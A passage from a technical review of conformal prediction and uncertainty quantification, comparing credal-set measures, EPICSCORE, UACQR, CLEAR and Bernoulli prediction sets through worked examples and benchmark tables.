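Nonspecificity is the base-2 logarithm of the set size, averaged over all error levels between 0 and 1. Input A gets a set of three labels at error levels below 0.02, two labels between 0.02 and 0.10, and one label above 0.10. Its nonspecificity is therefore 0.02 × 1.58 + 0.08 × 1, or 0.11 bits.

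The third is the entropy range, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set. The lowest is always zero, because a credal set built this way includes the distribution that gives the top label a probability of 1. The entropy range is therefore the entropy of the flattest distribution the bounds allow, which is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for input A and (0.48, 0.48, 0.04) for input B.

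| | Input A | Input B | Highest possible value with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set size at α = 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Second-largest p-value | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Generalised Hartley nonspecificity | 0.11 bits | 0.72 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Entropy range | 0.54 bits | 1.20 bits | 1.58 bits |

All three measures rank input B as more uncertain without requiring a choice of error level, and they produce fewer ties than set size. But they do not add a new source of information about the model's knowledge. The second-largest p-value is the share of error levels at which the set has more than one label, so it too summarises set sizes across levels.

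With a single first-order predictor, inputs with the same prediction still get the same p-values. The coin tossed 10,000 times and the coin never tossed therefore get the same credal set, and no measure of that set can distinguish the two coins.

In February, Chau and colleagues also used a measure that adds up (π_{k−1} − π_k)π_k over the list. With two labels, it reduces to (1 − π₂)π₂, which is highest when π₂ = 0.5 and zero when both p-values are 1. So it would assign no uncertainty when the data support both labels equally well. The later version omits this measure from its comparisons.

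### From epistemic to total uncertainty

The February version defines epistemic predictive uncertainty as uncertainty that arises because several predictive models are plausible. A credal set contains several distributions, so its spread seemed a natural measure of this uncertainty. Chau and colleagues likened that spread to the spread of a Bayesian posterior, and likened set size to the size of a region where one averaged prediction has most of its probability.

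The later version calls the measures "total conformal uncertainty". According to this version, they reflect variation in the labels, errors in the fitted model and the limited size of the calibration set, without separating these components. This is mainly because the credal set need not shrink to a single distribution even when nothing remains to be learned.

Small calibration sets cause part of this. The formula for a p-value counts the candidate's own score, so with n calibration examples no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). Even if the predictor is perfect, the second-largest p-value is at least 0.05 with 19 calibration examples and at least 0.002 with 500. This minimum approaches zero as the calibration set grows, but in most problems the second-largest p-value does not.

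Suppose that every input is a coin known to be fair and the model correctly predicts (0.5, 0.5) each time. Every calibration example then has a LAC score of 0.5, whichever way the coin landed. For a new coin, heads and tails also score 0.5, so all n calibration scores are at least as large as each candidate's score. Both p-values are

(1 + n) / (n + 1) = 1.

The bounds now exclude nothing, so the credal set contains every distribution over heads and tails. The second-largest p-value is 1, and both the nonspecificity and the entropy range are 1 bit. These are the highest possible values for two labels, even though the chance of heads is known exactly. More calibration data would not change them.

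The correct credal set for a known fair coin has one member, (0.5, 0.5). This construction cannot produce that set from any list of p-values, because its credal set always includes the distribution that gives the top label a probability of 1. Chau and colleagues prove that the set has a single member only when π₂ = 0, and that the member is then this distribution. The construction therefore cannot represent complete knowledge of the chances when the outcome is random.

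The result for the coin also depends on details unrelated to what is known about it. Chau and colleagues assumed in February that ties are broken at random. If each candidate label gets its own random number, the second-largest p-value varies from coin to coin and averages about one third. With the basic version of APS, where heads always ranks first and scores 0.5 while tails scores 1, that p-value is about one half.

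An input's p-values also depend on the other inputs in the dataset. If only 10% of inputs are fair coins and the rest have obvious labels that the model predicts with certainty, both sides of a coin have LAC p-values of about 0.10. The second-largest p-value after the first step is then 0.10 instead of 1, although the coin and the prediction are the same as before. A p-value compares a score with the calibration scores, so these measures are better suited to ranking inputs within one dataset than to measuring how much is unknown about any of them.

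Chau and colleagues also tested large samples in a less extreme case. They simulated a three-class problem with random labels and fitted a logistic regression of the correct form, so that its predicted probabilities would be nearly exact with enough training data. They used LAC, repeated the experiment 40 times and averaged each measure over 3,000 inputs. For comparison, they computed the same averages with the true probabilities and a calibration sample of 200,000.

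| | 30,000 training and 30,000 calibration examples | True probabilities and 200,000 calibration examples |
|---|---|---|
| Second-largest p-value | 0.1625 | 0.1629 |
| Generalised Hartley nonspecificity | 0.1881 | 0.1886 |
| Entropy range | 0.6740 | 0.6753 |

The measures settled at positive values that were almost the same with the fitted model as with the true probabilities. Ignorance about those probabilities therefore cannot explain the values in the second column. The measures fell when the researchers made the labels less random while keeping the inputs the same, and they reached zero when each input determined its label. One simulated problem is enough to rule out the epistemic interpretation as a general rule, but it does not show how large the aleatoric part is in other problems.

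### A conjecture about learning without a prior

A person whose credal set initially includes every conceivable prior cannot learn from data. Caprio and colleagues observe that conformal prediction also seems to start with no prior assumptions, yet its p-values can exclude many distributions. They conjecture that this is possible because conformal prediction satisfies half-coherence, a weaker condition than the coherence that theories of imprecise probability usually require.

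They also remark that a different score may reduce the credal set, and that reducing it further may eventually require more data. The need for more data fits an epistemic interpretation, since more data should reduce ignorance. The effect of the score fits it less well, because changing from LAC to APS reduces the second-largest p-value for the fair coin from 1 to about one half without adding any information about the coin. Caprio sees an advantage in making this dependence on the score visible, because one can then compare how different scores affect a particular measure of uncertainty.

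### Choosing which examples to label

No one can directly observe a model's true epistemic uncertainty, so Chau and colleagues tested whether the measures lead to better decisions. One test was active learning, in which a model chooses the unlabelled examples that people should label next. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should improve this choice.

In the February version, they used three datasets of handwritten digits and one of printed letters. They trained random forests, computed APS p-values and asked for 300 labels, each time for the most uncertain example. They compared their measures with set sizes at five error levels between 0.01 and 0.3. On the second digit dataset, the final accuracy was 97.7% with the second-largest p-value and at most 97.0% with set size. On letters, it was 82.0% compared with at most 81.3%. On the other two datasets, set size at its best error level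 beat the second-largest p-value by 0.1 percentage points. No single error level was best on all four datasets, so a user who relied on set size would not have known which one to choose.

This comparison included no measure taken directly from the predicted probabilities. In the later version, Chau and colleagues added several, including one minus the top probability, which is often called softmax confidence when the model is a neural network. They also kept the calibration examples separate from the start, although they still used these examples to decide which labels to request. In the February experiment, they had added newly labelled examples to the pool that they split into training and calibration data. The model had selected those examples for being uncertain, so they were no longer exchangeable with ordinary ones.

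The table below gives accuracy averaged over the whole labelling process, so its values cannot be compared with the final accuracies above. The last row gives the best result for set size across error levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

| Measure used to choose examples | Digits 1 | Digits 2 | Digits 3 | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | 95.7% | 96.1% | 93.6% | 79.6% |
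| Second-largest p-value, APS | 95.6% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 79.7% |
| Second-largest p-value, LAC | 94.5% | 94.4% | 91.9% | 76.0% |
| Generalised Hartley, LAC | 94.9% | 94.6% | 92.6% | 77.2% |
| Best LAC set size | 95.3% | 95.9% | 93.2% | 80.1% |

With APS, the second-largest p-value was about as good as the top probability, slightly better on two datasets and slightly worse on the other two. With LAC, it was clearly worse, and set size at its best level beat every credal measure on all four datasets. That comparison favours set size somewhat, because nobody would know the best level in advance. Still, the February result that p-values are more useful than set size does not hold for every score.

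The way LAC's score works helps explain its poor results. A label's LAC p-value depends on its own predicted probability and the calibration scores, so ranking inputs by the second-largest p-value is almost the same as ranking them by the second-highest probability. That probability is 0.5 for a prediction split evenly between two letters, but only about 0.04 for one spread evenly over 26, so the prediction spread over 26 letters counts as much more certain. A forest trained on few examples may spread its votes widely, so using this measure could mean skipping examples about which the forest has learned little.

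Even clear gains in these experiments would be weak evidence that a measure isolates epistemic uncertainty. Most handwritten digits and printed letters have a definite correct label, so total uncertainty about them is mostly epistemic. A stronger test would add many examples with random labels to the pool and check whether selecting examples by the measure wastes requests on them.

### Deciding when not to answer

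The other main test was selective prediction, where a model answers only the inputs with the lowest measured uncertainty. If the uncertainty measure ranks inputs well, accuracy should rise as the model rejects more of them. Chau and colleagues summarise this by averaging the accuracy on the remaining inputs over a range of rejection rates.

In February, they used APS with pretrained networks on four image datasets. On CIFAR-100, the average accuracy was 88.2% with the second-largest p-value and 86.8% with the best of five set sizes. The differences were much smaller on the other three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the best set size did slightly better (97.4% compared with 97.3%). But a poorly chosen error level could make set size much less accurate. At α = 0.3, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 81.5%.

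The later version covers seven combinations of dataset and network, each with ten random splits into calibration and test images. The results below are for LAC, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 90%. ImageNetV2 is a newer collection of photographs for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and two networks of different quality classified it.

| Dataset | Second-largest p-value | Generalised Hartley | Entropy range | One minus the top probability | Best of three set sizes |
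|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.18% | 99.11% | 99.16% | 99.11% | 98.86% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.94% | 98.94% | 98.94% | 98.75% | 98.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.29% | 87.31% | 87.26% | 87.28% | 86.08% |
| Caltech-101 | 97.69% | 97.82% | 97.72% | 96.73% | 95.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 83.46% | 85.14% | 85.06% | 85.30% | 84.29% |
| ImageNetV2, stronger network | 86.17% | 88.07% | 88.02% | 86.88% | 87.06% |
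| ImageNetV2, weaker network | 74.51% | 79.12% | 78.76% | 79.39% | 77.76% |

Generalised Hartley nonspecificity beat the best set size in every row, which supports using all the p-values rather than one cut-off. Its advantage over the top probability was much less consistent. It was about one percentage point better on Caltech-101 and on ImageNetV2 with the stronger network, but slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet and on ImageNetV2 with the weaker network. The differences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were negligible.

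The second-largest p-value, the main measure in the February version, did worse than the best set size on Tiny ImageNet and with both ImageNetV2 networks. These are the problems with the most classes, where the second-highest probability can be small even though the prediction is very uncertain. The conformal step can also add very little. The second-highest predicted probability, without any calibration, gave 97.68% on Caltech-101 and 74.51% on ImageNetV2 with the weaker network, compared with 97.69% and 74.51% for the p-value. The gain over softmax confidence on Caltech-101 therefore came mainly from using the second label.

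In the later version, the top probability beat every credal measure on all seven combinations under the other scores, which were APS, RAPS and the related score SAPS. The February experiments used APS, so their favourable results depended on comparing the new measures only with set size.

Selective prediction also cannot show which kind of uncertainty a measure captures. A model should decline to answer both when an image is ambiguous and when it resembles nothing in the training data, because errors are likely in either case. The test therefore favors good measures of total uncertainty, which is how the later version describes these measures. Chau and colleagues also tried the measures on shifted images, where the two interpretations are easier to tell apart.

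### Why p-values do not distinguish inputs in regression

For numerical answers, the lists of p-values usually look the same at every input. With plain residuals as scores and 19 calibration examples, the predicted value at any input has a score of 0 and a p-value of 1. As the candidate answer moves away from the prediction, its score passes the calibration scores one by one, and its p-value falls by 0.05 each time until it reaches 0.05. The p-values therefore take the same 20 values, from 0.05 to 1, at every input.

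Chau and colleagues turn this observation into an impossibility theorem, which has two main conditions.

1. The n calibration scores are all different.
2. At every input, the candidate answers can produce every score from the smallest calibration score upwards.

The p-values at each input then take all the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. Each distribution over answers implies a distribution over these p-values, and by the theorem, the credal set at every input implies the same set of distributions over p-values. Any measure computed from that set is therefore the same at every input and cannot indicate where the model is more or less certain. The February version proved this for only one of its measures, but the later theorem covers all measures of this kind.

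The second-largest p-value, for example, is always n/(n + 1). It is 0.95 with 19 calibration examples and approaches 1 as the calibration set grows, however accurate the model is. In classification, the lists of p-values for inputs A and B could differ because each input has only a few candidate labels, and their scores fall at different places among the calibration scores.

Residuals scaled by σ(x) also satisfy the second condition, because their scores start at 0 and have no upper limit. The intervals still have different widths at different inputs. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the p-values and not the distances between the answers that receive them. But at every error level that gives a finite interval, the width is proportional to σ(x), so combining intervals from many levels would rank the inputs exactly as a single interval does.

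Conformalised quantile regression can violate the second condition. In the earlier example with estimated quantiles of 10 and 20, the lowest possible score is −5, for an outcome of 15. If another input has a wider gap between its quantiles, a calibration example there could score −7. No outcome at the first input can score that low, so its largest p-value is below 1 and its list differs from those at other inputs. Scores based on a predicted probability density can have a similar effect if the density at one input never gets as high as it does at some calibration examples. In both cases, the p-values can distinguish inputs, but only by how narrow or concentrated the model's prediction is.

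## Adding model uncertainty to the nonconformity score

When the score uses a single fitted predictor, epistemic uncertainty about an input can enlarge its prediction set only by changing the prediction. Several researchers therefore include an estimate of the model's uncertainty in the score, so that sets grow where data are sparse. Marginal coverage holds even if this estimate is poor, as long as it is computed without the calibration examples used to set the threshold.

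A method is sensitive to epistemic uncertainty if its sets grow when the model's epistemic uncertainty about an input rises and everything else stays the same. A method can be sensitive in this way without separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which requires that a user can tell how much of a set's size is due to each.

### How EPICSCORE works

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) proposes EPICSCORE, a method that works on top of any existing score s(x, y).

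1. Fit the model and the score on the training set as usual.
2. Split the calibration set in two. For each example in the first half, record the input and the score of its true answer. Call these pairs D.
3. Fit a Bayesian model to D. At each input x, the model gives many plausible distributions of the score, one for each parameter value θ, and weights them by their posterior probability. Average them to get a single distribution function, F(s | x, D) = ∫ F(s | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.
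4. Define the new score as s′(x, y) = F(s(x, y) | x, D).
5. Compute the new scores on the second half of the calibration set, find the threshold t as usual, and keep every answer with s′(x, y) ≤ t.

The new score is a percentile. A residual of 14 might be at the 98th percentile for an input where the model's errors are small and well known, and at the 79th for an input where they are not. If the original score is the absolute residual, the interval is

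f(x) ± F⁻¹(t | x, D).

Suppose t is 0.90 and the averaged distribution of the residual is roughly normal with mean 10 at each of two inputs. The standard deviation is 2 at the input with many calibration examples nearby and 5 at the input with few. The half-widths are then 10 + 1.28 × 2 = 12.6 and 10 + 1.28 × 5 = 16.4. If the starting point is conformalised quantile regression (CQR), F⁻¹(t | x, D) replaces the constant that CQR adds at both ends of the interval.

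Steps 3 and 5 need different examples because the first half was already used to construct the score. This leaves fewer examples for setting the threshold, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. Cabezas and colleagues also prove that if F converges to the true distribution of the scores, coverage at each individual input approaches 1 − α as the calibration set grows.

For classification, the simplest version of EPICSCORE is APS with Bayesian averages in place of the classifier's probabilities. But these averages are still first-order predictions, so the two coins from earlier still get the same set. Sets grow in sparse regions only if averaging flattens the probabilities there, for example because the plausible models favour different labels.

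### A region with almost no data

Cabezas and colleagues illustrate EPICSCORE with simulated data. About 85% of the inputs lie between 0 and 1.5 or between 8 and 10, where outcomes have little noise. The rest lie between 1.5 and 8, where outcomes are noisy, and cluster around the middle of that range, so fewer than one input in 1,000 falls between 7 and 8. The base model predicts the average outcome of the ten nearest neighbours.

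Scaled residuals gave wide intervals in the middle of the noisy region but narrow ones between 7 and 8, where there were too few residuals to estimate their spread. EPICSCORE, with a Bayesian model made of regression trees, gave wide intervals in both places.

So EPICSCORE can respond to a lack of data. But the example doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, because outcomes between 7 and 8 are as noisy as those in the middle of the region. Even someone who knew the true relationship would need wide intervals there. A gap in one of the low-noise regions would have separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty better.

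### Results on 13 datasets

Cabezas and colleagues then compared methods on 13 regression datasets, with 50 random splits each and a coverage target of 90% (α = 0.1). Their main measure was the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. For example, an interval from 8 to 22 scores 14 if the outcome is 15, and 14 + 20 × 1 = 34 if the outcome is 23. Lower scores are better, and the true quantiles give the lowest expected score.

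They tried three Bayesian models of the score: a neural network with dropout (which switches off random parts of the network to imitate a range of plausible networks), regression trees and a Gaussian process. The table gives average interval scores for five of the datasets, with CQR as the original score.

| Dataset | EPICSCORE, neural network | EPICSCORE, trees | EPICSCORE, Gaussian process | CQR |
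|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Concrete strength | 44.4 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Superconductors | 70.2 | 74.4 | 80.3 | 75.5 |
| Protein structure | 17.4 | 17.7 | 18.1 | 17.7 |
| Student achievement | 987 | 985 | 980 | 978 |

The neural network version was the best method, or statistically tied for best, on 12 of the 13 datasets. But performance depended heavily on the choice of Bayesian model. On the superconductor data, the neural network version scored about 7% better than CQR, while the Gaussian process version scored about 6% worse.

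These gains may not come from modelling epistemic uncertainty. EPICSCORE also learns how the size of the errors varies between inputs, which helps even if the model's epistemic uncertainty is the same everywhere. When the original score was the absolute residual, EPICSCORE lowered the interval score on the superconductor data from 68.2 to 53.4, but ordinary scaled residuals already reached 55.0. A fairer test of the Bayesian part would compare EPICSCORE with the same percentile score computed from one fitted distribution, without averaging over θ. Victor Dheur and colleagues had already proposed such a score, but the experiments don't include it.

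### Isolated images and evidential scores

Cabezas and colleagues also tested EPICSCORE on CIFAR-100, using a random forest that classified 47% of images correctly and a coverage target of 80%. Here they fitted the neural network directly to the APS scores instead of averaging class probabilities. When they grouped the test images by set size, the lowest coverage in any group was 73% with EPICSCORE and 55% with plain APS, so coverage depended less on set size with EPICSCORE.

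They then picked the 150 most isolated and the 150 most typical test images. EPICSCORE gave larger sets to the isolated images than APS did, and its sets for typical images varied less in size. But APS also gave larger sets to isolated images than to typical ones, even though it doesn't model epistemic uncertainty. All these images came from the same dataset, and isolated images may be harder to label, so the result is only weak evidence that EPICSCORE's larger sets reflect epistemic uncertainty in particular.

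Karimi and Samavi (2024), in *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, take a different approach to classification. They convert the network's raw output for each of K labels into a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ and define the model's uncertainty as

u = K / (K + Σ eₖ).

With three labels, u is 1 if there is no evidence and 0.1 if the evidence adds up to 27. Each label receives a value proportional to u, and its score is this value divided by the largest value of any label for the same input. Karimi and Samavi expect u to adapt the score to inputs far from the training data, but u is the same for every label, so it cancels in the division. The total evidence can still affect the score through the predicted probabilities (eₖ + 1) / (K + Σ eₖ). These are again a first-order prediction, and they are nearly equal when there is little evidence.

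Their main result is that the sets are small. On ImageNet with a 90% coverage target, the sets averaged 1.75 labels with a ResNet-152, compared with 2.67 for RAPS. They did not compare their method with LAC, which is designed to give small sets. With a ResNet-50, their sets averaged 2.04 labels, almost the same as the 2.05 that Kasa and Taylor found for LAC on ordinary ImageNet images. Small average sets on familiar images do not show whether a score responds to epistemic uncertainty.

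### Widening intervals where models disagree

In regression, disagreement within an ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty more directly. Rossellini and colleagues use it to vary CQR's correction between inputs. Their method, uncertainty-aware CQR (UACQR), fits many estimates of each quantile, for example on random resamples of the training data. It has two variants.

UACQR-S widens each end of the interval in proportion to the standard deviation of the estimates:

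from q̂₅(x) − t·g₅(x) to q̂₉₅(x) + t·g₉₅(x),

where g₅(x) and g₉₅(x) are the standard deviations and calibration determines t. Suppose the average estimates are 10 and 20 at two inputs, but the standard deviation is 1 at a well-studied input and 4 at a poorly studied one. With t = 0.5, the intervals run from 9.5 to 20.5 and from 8 to 22. CQR would give both inputs the same interval.

UACQR-P sorts the models' estimates of each quantile at each input and uses the calibration data to select which ranks become the interval's endpoints. Suppose five models estimate the lower quantile as 7, 9, 10, 11 and 12 and the upper quantile as 18, 19, 20, 22 and 26. The interval might then run from the second-lowest lower estimate, 9, to the second-highest upper estimate, 22. If even the most extreme estimates give too little coverage, the interval becomes infinite.

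In the simulation where CQR covered too few outcomes near 0, both variants covered close to 90% across the whole range. The neural networks in that simulation were overfitted and needed a large correction. Rossellini and colleagues used quantile regression forests on nine real datasets, and the interval score of UACQR-S was within 2% of CQR's on each one. They explain that such models often reach nearly 90% coverage before calibration. The multiplier t is then close to zero, so changing what it multiplies has little effect on the intervals.

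The multiplier can be negative when the initial intervals are too wide on average. With t = −0.5 in the example above, the interval is 10.5 to 19.5 at the well-studied input and 12 to 18 at the poorly studied one, so more disagreement makes the interval narrower. UACQR-S therefore widens intervals in response to ignorance only when the initial intervals cover too little.

UACQR-P did better on the real datasets, with lower interval scores than CQR on seven of the nine. But in the EPICSCORE experiments, which used gradient-boosted trees instead of forests, it did worse than CQR on all 13 datasets. These included concrete strength and house prices, where it had beaten CQR with forests. Its success evidently depends on the models in the ensemble.

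### Interval widths on unusual inputs

*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares some authors with EPICSCORE, tested more directly whether these methods respond to sparse data. It divided the average interval width for unusual test inputs by the average for ordinary ones, so a ratio above 1 means wider intervals on unusual inputs. The table shows results for six of the paper's twelve datasets.

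| Dataset | CQR | UACQR-S | UACQR-P | EPICSCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Airfoil noise | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Student achievement | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Power plant output | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Red wine quality | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| House prices | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.50 |

EPICSCORE's ratio was at least as high as CQR's on all twelve datasets, so adding model uncertainty shifted width towards unusual inputs, though often by very little. On three datasets, EPICSCORE still gave unusual inputs narrower intervals than ordinary ones. Outcomes for unusual inputs may be less noisy, so the narrower intervals are not necessarily a mistake, but they do mean that wide intervals are not a reliable way to identify unusual inputs.

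The paper suggests two reasons why the effect can be weak. EPICSCORE may need a large calibration set to learn how scores are distributed at different inputs. Common Bayesian models can also be overconfident where data are sparse. Regression trees, for example, may extend a constant prediction far beyond the last training example.

### CLEAR: separate scales for noise and disagreement

UACQR takes its estimate of the noise as given and adjusts only the correction for disagreement. Many other methods add the two estimates in equal proportion and then rescale the total. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, argue that either estimate can be far too large or too small, and give each its own scale. Their interval is

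C(x) = f(x) ± (γ₁ · a(x) + γ₂ · e(x)),

where a(x) estimates the aleatoric spread of outcomes and e(x) measures disagreement within an ensemble. (Both terms can differ between the upper and lower ends.)

In the main version, the ensemble has 100 models, each fitted to a random resample of the training data. The ensemble's median is the prediction f(x), and e(x) is the distance from the median to the ensemble's outer quantiles. To get a(x), Azizi and colleagues fit quantiles to the residuals y − f(x) instead of the outcomes. If the residual model is too simple, at worst it estimates the same noise level everywhere, whereas an outcome model that is too simple can include the overall trend in its noise estimate.

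CLEAR chooses the two scales as follows.

1. Take a grid of about 4,000 values between 0 and 100 for the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁.
2. For each λ, find the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on the calibration set.
3. Among the resulting intervals, choose those with the lowest quantile loss, which is the interval score multiplied by a constant.

By default, CLEAR uses the same examples for the last two steps, so it has no exact finite-sample guarantee. A conformalised variant chooses λ on one set of examples and γ₁ on another, which restores the guarantee.

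Azizi and colleagues tested CLEAR on 17 datasets with a 95% coverage target, and it was the best method on 15. A baseline that used only the ensemble's disagreement had intervals 17.5% wider than CLEAR's on average, and a bootstrapped form of CQR had intervals 28.3% wider. But when they fitted the CQR baseline's quantiles to residuals, as CLEAR does, its intervals were only 3% wider than CLEAR's and its quantile loss was 9.4% higher. Most of the reduction in width relative to CQR therefore came from estimating the noise better rather than from adding the epistemic term.

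The epistemic term matters more where data are sparse. In simulations with constant noise, the improved CQR baseline covered too few outcomes far from the bulk of the data. The ensemble baseline's intervals were too narrow where data were plentiful and too wide where they were sparse. Only CLEAR stayed near the target coverage throughout.

CLEAR also clearly outperformed both variants of UACQR on 14 of the 17 datasets. The published results do not allow a similar comparison with EPICSCORE, because Azizi and colleagues compared their interval scores with EPICSCORE's as if both were for 95% intervals, but EPICSCORE's target was 90%. A related method, *JUCAL* (2026), extends joint calibration to the class probabilities of deep ensembles.

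### Why a coverage target cannot set the balance

Coverage alone cannot determine how much weight the two terms should get, because for every ratio λ, some γ₁ reaches the target coverage. Suppose half of the inputs are noisy but well studied, with a(x) = 4 and e(x) = 1. The other half have little noise but are poorly studied, with a(x) = 1 and e(x) = 4. Suppose also that the noise and the model error are normally distributed, with a(x) and e(x) as their correct standard deviations. The total standard deviation is then √17, or about 4.1, for every input. Three choices of λ give the following 90% intervals.

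| Terms used | Half-width, noisy inputs | Half-width, poorly studied inputs | Coverage in the two groups | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric only (λ = 0) | 21.1 | 5.3 | 100% and 80% | 30.3 |
| Both equally (λ = 1) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 90% and 90% | 17.0 |
| Epistemic only (λ → ∞) | 5.3 | 21.1 | 80% and 100% | 30.3 |

All three have 90% coverage overall. Equal weights get the best interval score because the score penalises both intervals that are wider than necessary in one group and intervals that often miss in the other.

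Choosing the narrowest intervals that reach the coverage target can favour the wrong ones. In an example from Azizi and colleagues, half of the inputs have outcomes spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the other half between −2 and 2. The correct central 90% intervals have an average width of 2.7. Covering every outcome in the first half but only 80% in the second reduces the average width to 2.6, with the same overall coverage.

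Even the interval score cannot always determine the balance. If a(x) is twice e(x) at every input, the half-width is γ₁(2 + λ)e(x). Calibration then adjusts γ₁ so that every λ gives the same intervals, and therefore the same result on any measure of their quality. The data can identify λ only to the extent that the two estimates vary differently across inputs.

### Why a wide interval does not reveal its cause

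The law of total variance shows how noise and ignorance combine when one averages over plausible models. If model θ predicts an outcome with mean μ_θ(x) and noise variance σ_θ²(x), the variance of the averaged prediction is

Var(Y | x) = E[σ_θ²(x)] + Var[μ_θ(x)].

The expected noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means, which reflects disagreement between the models, is the epistemic part. Azizi and colleagues give an example in which the noise has a standard deviation of 1 but the mean is known only to within a standard deviation of 10. The table also includes the opposite case.

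| | Little noise, mean poorly known | Much noise, mean well known |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from noise | 1 | 100 |
| Variance from uncertainty about the mean | 100 | 1 |
| Total variance | 101 | 101 |
| 95% interval | ± 19.7 | ± 19.7 |

If the mean were known exactly, the interval would shrink to ± 2.0 in the first case but barely change in the second. A user who sees only the interval cannot tell which case applies, even though the method fully accounts for both uncertainties. The user also needs to see the two variances.

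EPICSCORE's Bayesian model could supply such a breakdown for the score, but not for the outcome. The aleatoric part would be the variation of scores at x, and the epistemic part would be the uncertainty about their distribution. This does not separate noise from model error, because the absolute residual |ε + δ(x)| already contains both. If the underlying predictor is badly wrong in a region with plenty of calibration data, the Bayesian model estimates the size of the errors there precisely, and their variation counts as aleatoric. More calibration data would reduce EPICSCORE's epistemic part towards zero without improving the predictor.

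UACQR and CLEAR estimate noise and disagreement separately before adding them, so both estimates can be reported with each interval. CREDO, a credal method, also reports a similar breakdown. Sale and colleagues leave open whether conformal prediction should separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Whether CLEAR's terms can be taken at face value

If CLEAR's epistemic and aleatoric terms measure what their names suggest, collecting more data should reduce the epistemic term and leave the aleatoric term roughly unchanged. Azizi and colleagues ran a similar test on house prices in Ames, Iowa. They varied the number of features and the share of the training data used, and recorded the average ratio of the scaled epistemic term to the scaled aleatoric term.

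| Features and data | λ | γ₁ | Epistemic term relative to aleatoric term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, all data | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| All 80 features, all data | 14.45 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| All 80 features, 50% of data | 17.97 | 0.09 | 14 |
| All 80 features, 20% of data | 100 | 0.01 | 250 |

The ratio moves in the expected direction, so it is useful for comparing these situations. Much of the variation in prices is irreducible with only two features, and epistemic uncertainty grows when there is less data.

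The sizes are harder to believe. A ratio of 250 would mean that prices contain almost no noise once the features are known. The noise given all 80 features does not depend on the number of sales used for training, yet γ₁ fell from 0.13 to 0.01 when there were fewer. Unless the unscaled noise estimate grew about thirteenfold, the reported noise shrank only because there was less data. λ = 100 is also the largest value in the grid, so the procedure might have chosen a higher one if it had been available.

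One reason is that CLEAR chooses λ to produce good intervals, not to measure the two uncertainties. If e(x) is ten times too small, λ will tend to be about ten times larger to compensate. If a(x) is unreliable, the procedure can shift weight to e(x), which makes the intervals more robust but the two terms less meaningful. Azizi and colleagues therefore say that λ is interpretable when both estimates are reliable up to a scale factor.

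CLEAR also adds widths, whereas the law of total variance adds variances. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 and model error with a standard deviation of 4 combine to a standard deviation of 5, but CLEAR's sum is 7 if both multipliers are 1. At an input with a noise standard deviation of 5 and no model error, the sum is 5. Both inputs need intervals of the same width, but CLEAR would give the first a wider one if the multipliers were equal.

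### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

All of these methods depend on disagreement being a good guide to error. Rossellini and colleagues note that their method suits models with high variance and low bias, whose errors change from one training sample to another. If all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, they agree, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty is close to zero.

This happens in the earlier world with the unused feature z. The members of an ensemble trained on plenty of data would agree on f(x) everywhere, so e(x) would be almost zero, and CLEAR would include all the remaining variation in a(x), the aleatoric term. Both terms would be the same in the world where the variation really is noise.

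Ensembles can reveal some errors of this kind if their members differ enough. CLEAR can combine several types of model and several ways of cleaning the data, and a member that used z would disagree sharply with the rest. In its main experiments, however, CLEAR selects one type of model for each dataset and varies only the resampled training data. The resulting disagreement measures approximation uncertainty but not what Hüllermeier and Waegeman call model uncertainty.

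## Building conformal sets from credal predictions

UACQR, CLEAR and similar methods reduce the disagreement within an ensemble to a number and use it to widen an interval. Another option is to keep the whole range of plausible distributions as a credal set and require the prediction set to work for all of them. Chau and colleagues derived their credal sets from conformal p-values, after calibration. Other researchers start with a credal set that represents the model's epistemic uncertainty, then calibrate to get a guarantee.

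### Bernoulli prediction sets

For classification, Javanmardi and colleagues propose Bernoulli prediction sets, in which each label k enters the set with its own probability b_k. The expected size is the sum of these probabilities. If the true label probabilities are p₁, …, p_K, the set contains the true label with probability b₁p₁ + … + b_Kp_K. The method chooses the inclusion probabilities that

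minimise b₁ + … + b_K, subject to b₁p₁ + … + b_Kp_K ≥ 1 − α for every p in the credal set.

The credal set might consist of an ensemble's predictions and all their weighted averages. Checking the individual predictions is then enough, because if coverage is at least 0.9 under each of them, it is at least 0.9 under any weighted average. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

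Suppose label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. The set {A, B} then has at least 90% coverage whichever distribution within these bounds is true. A single predicted distribution could not justify this guarantee.

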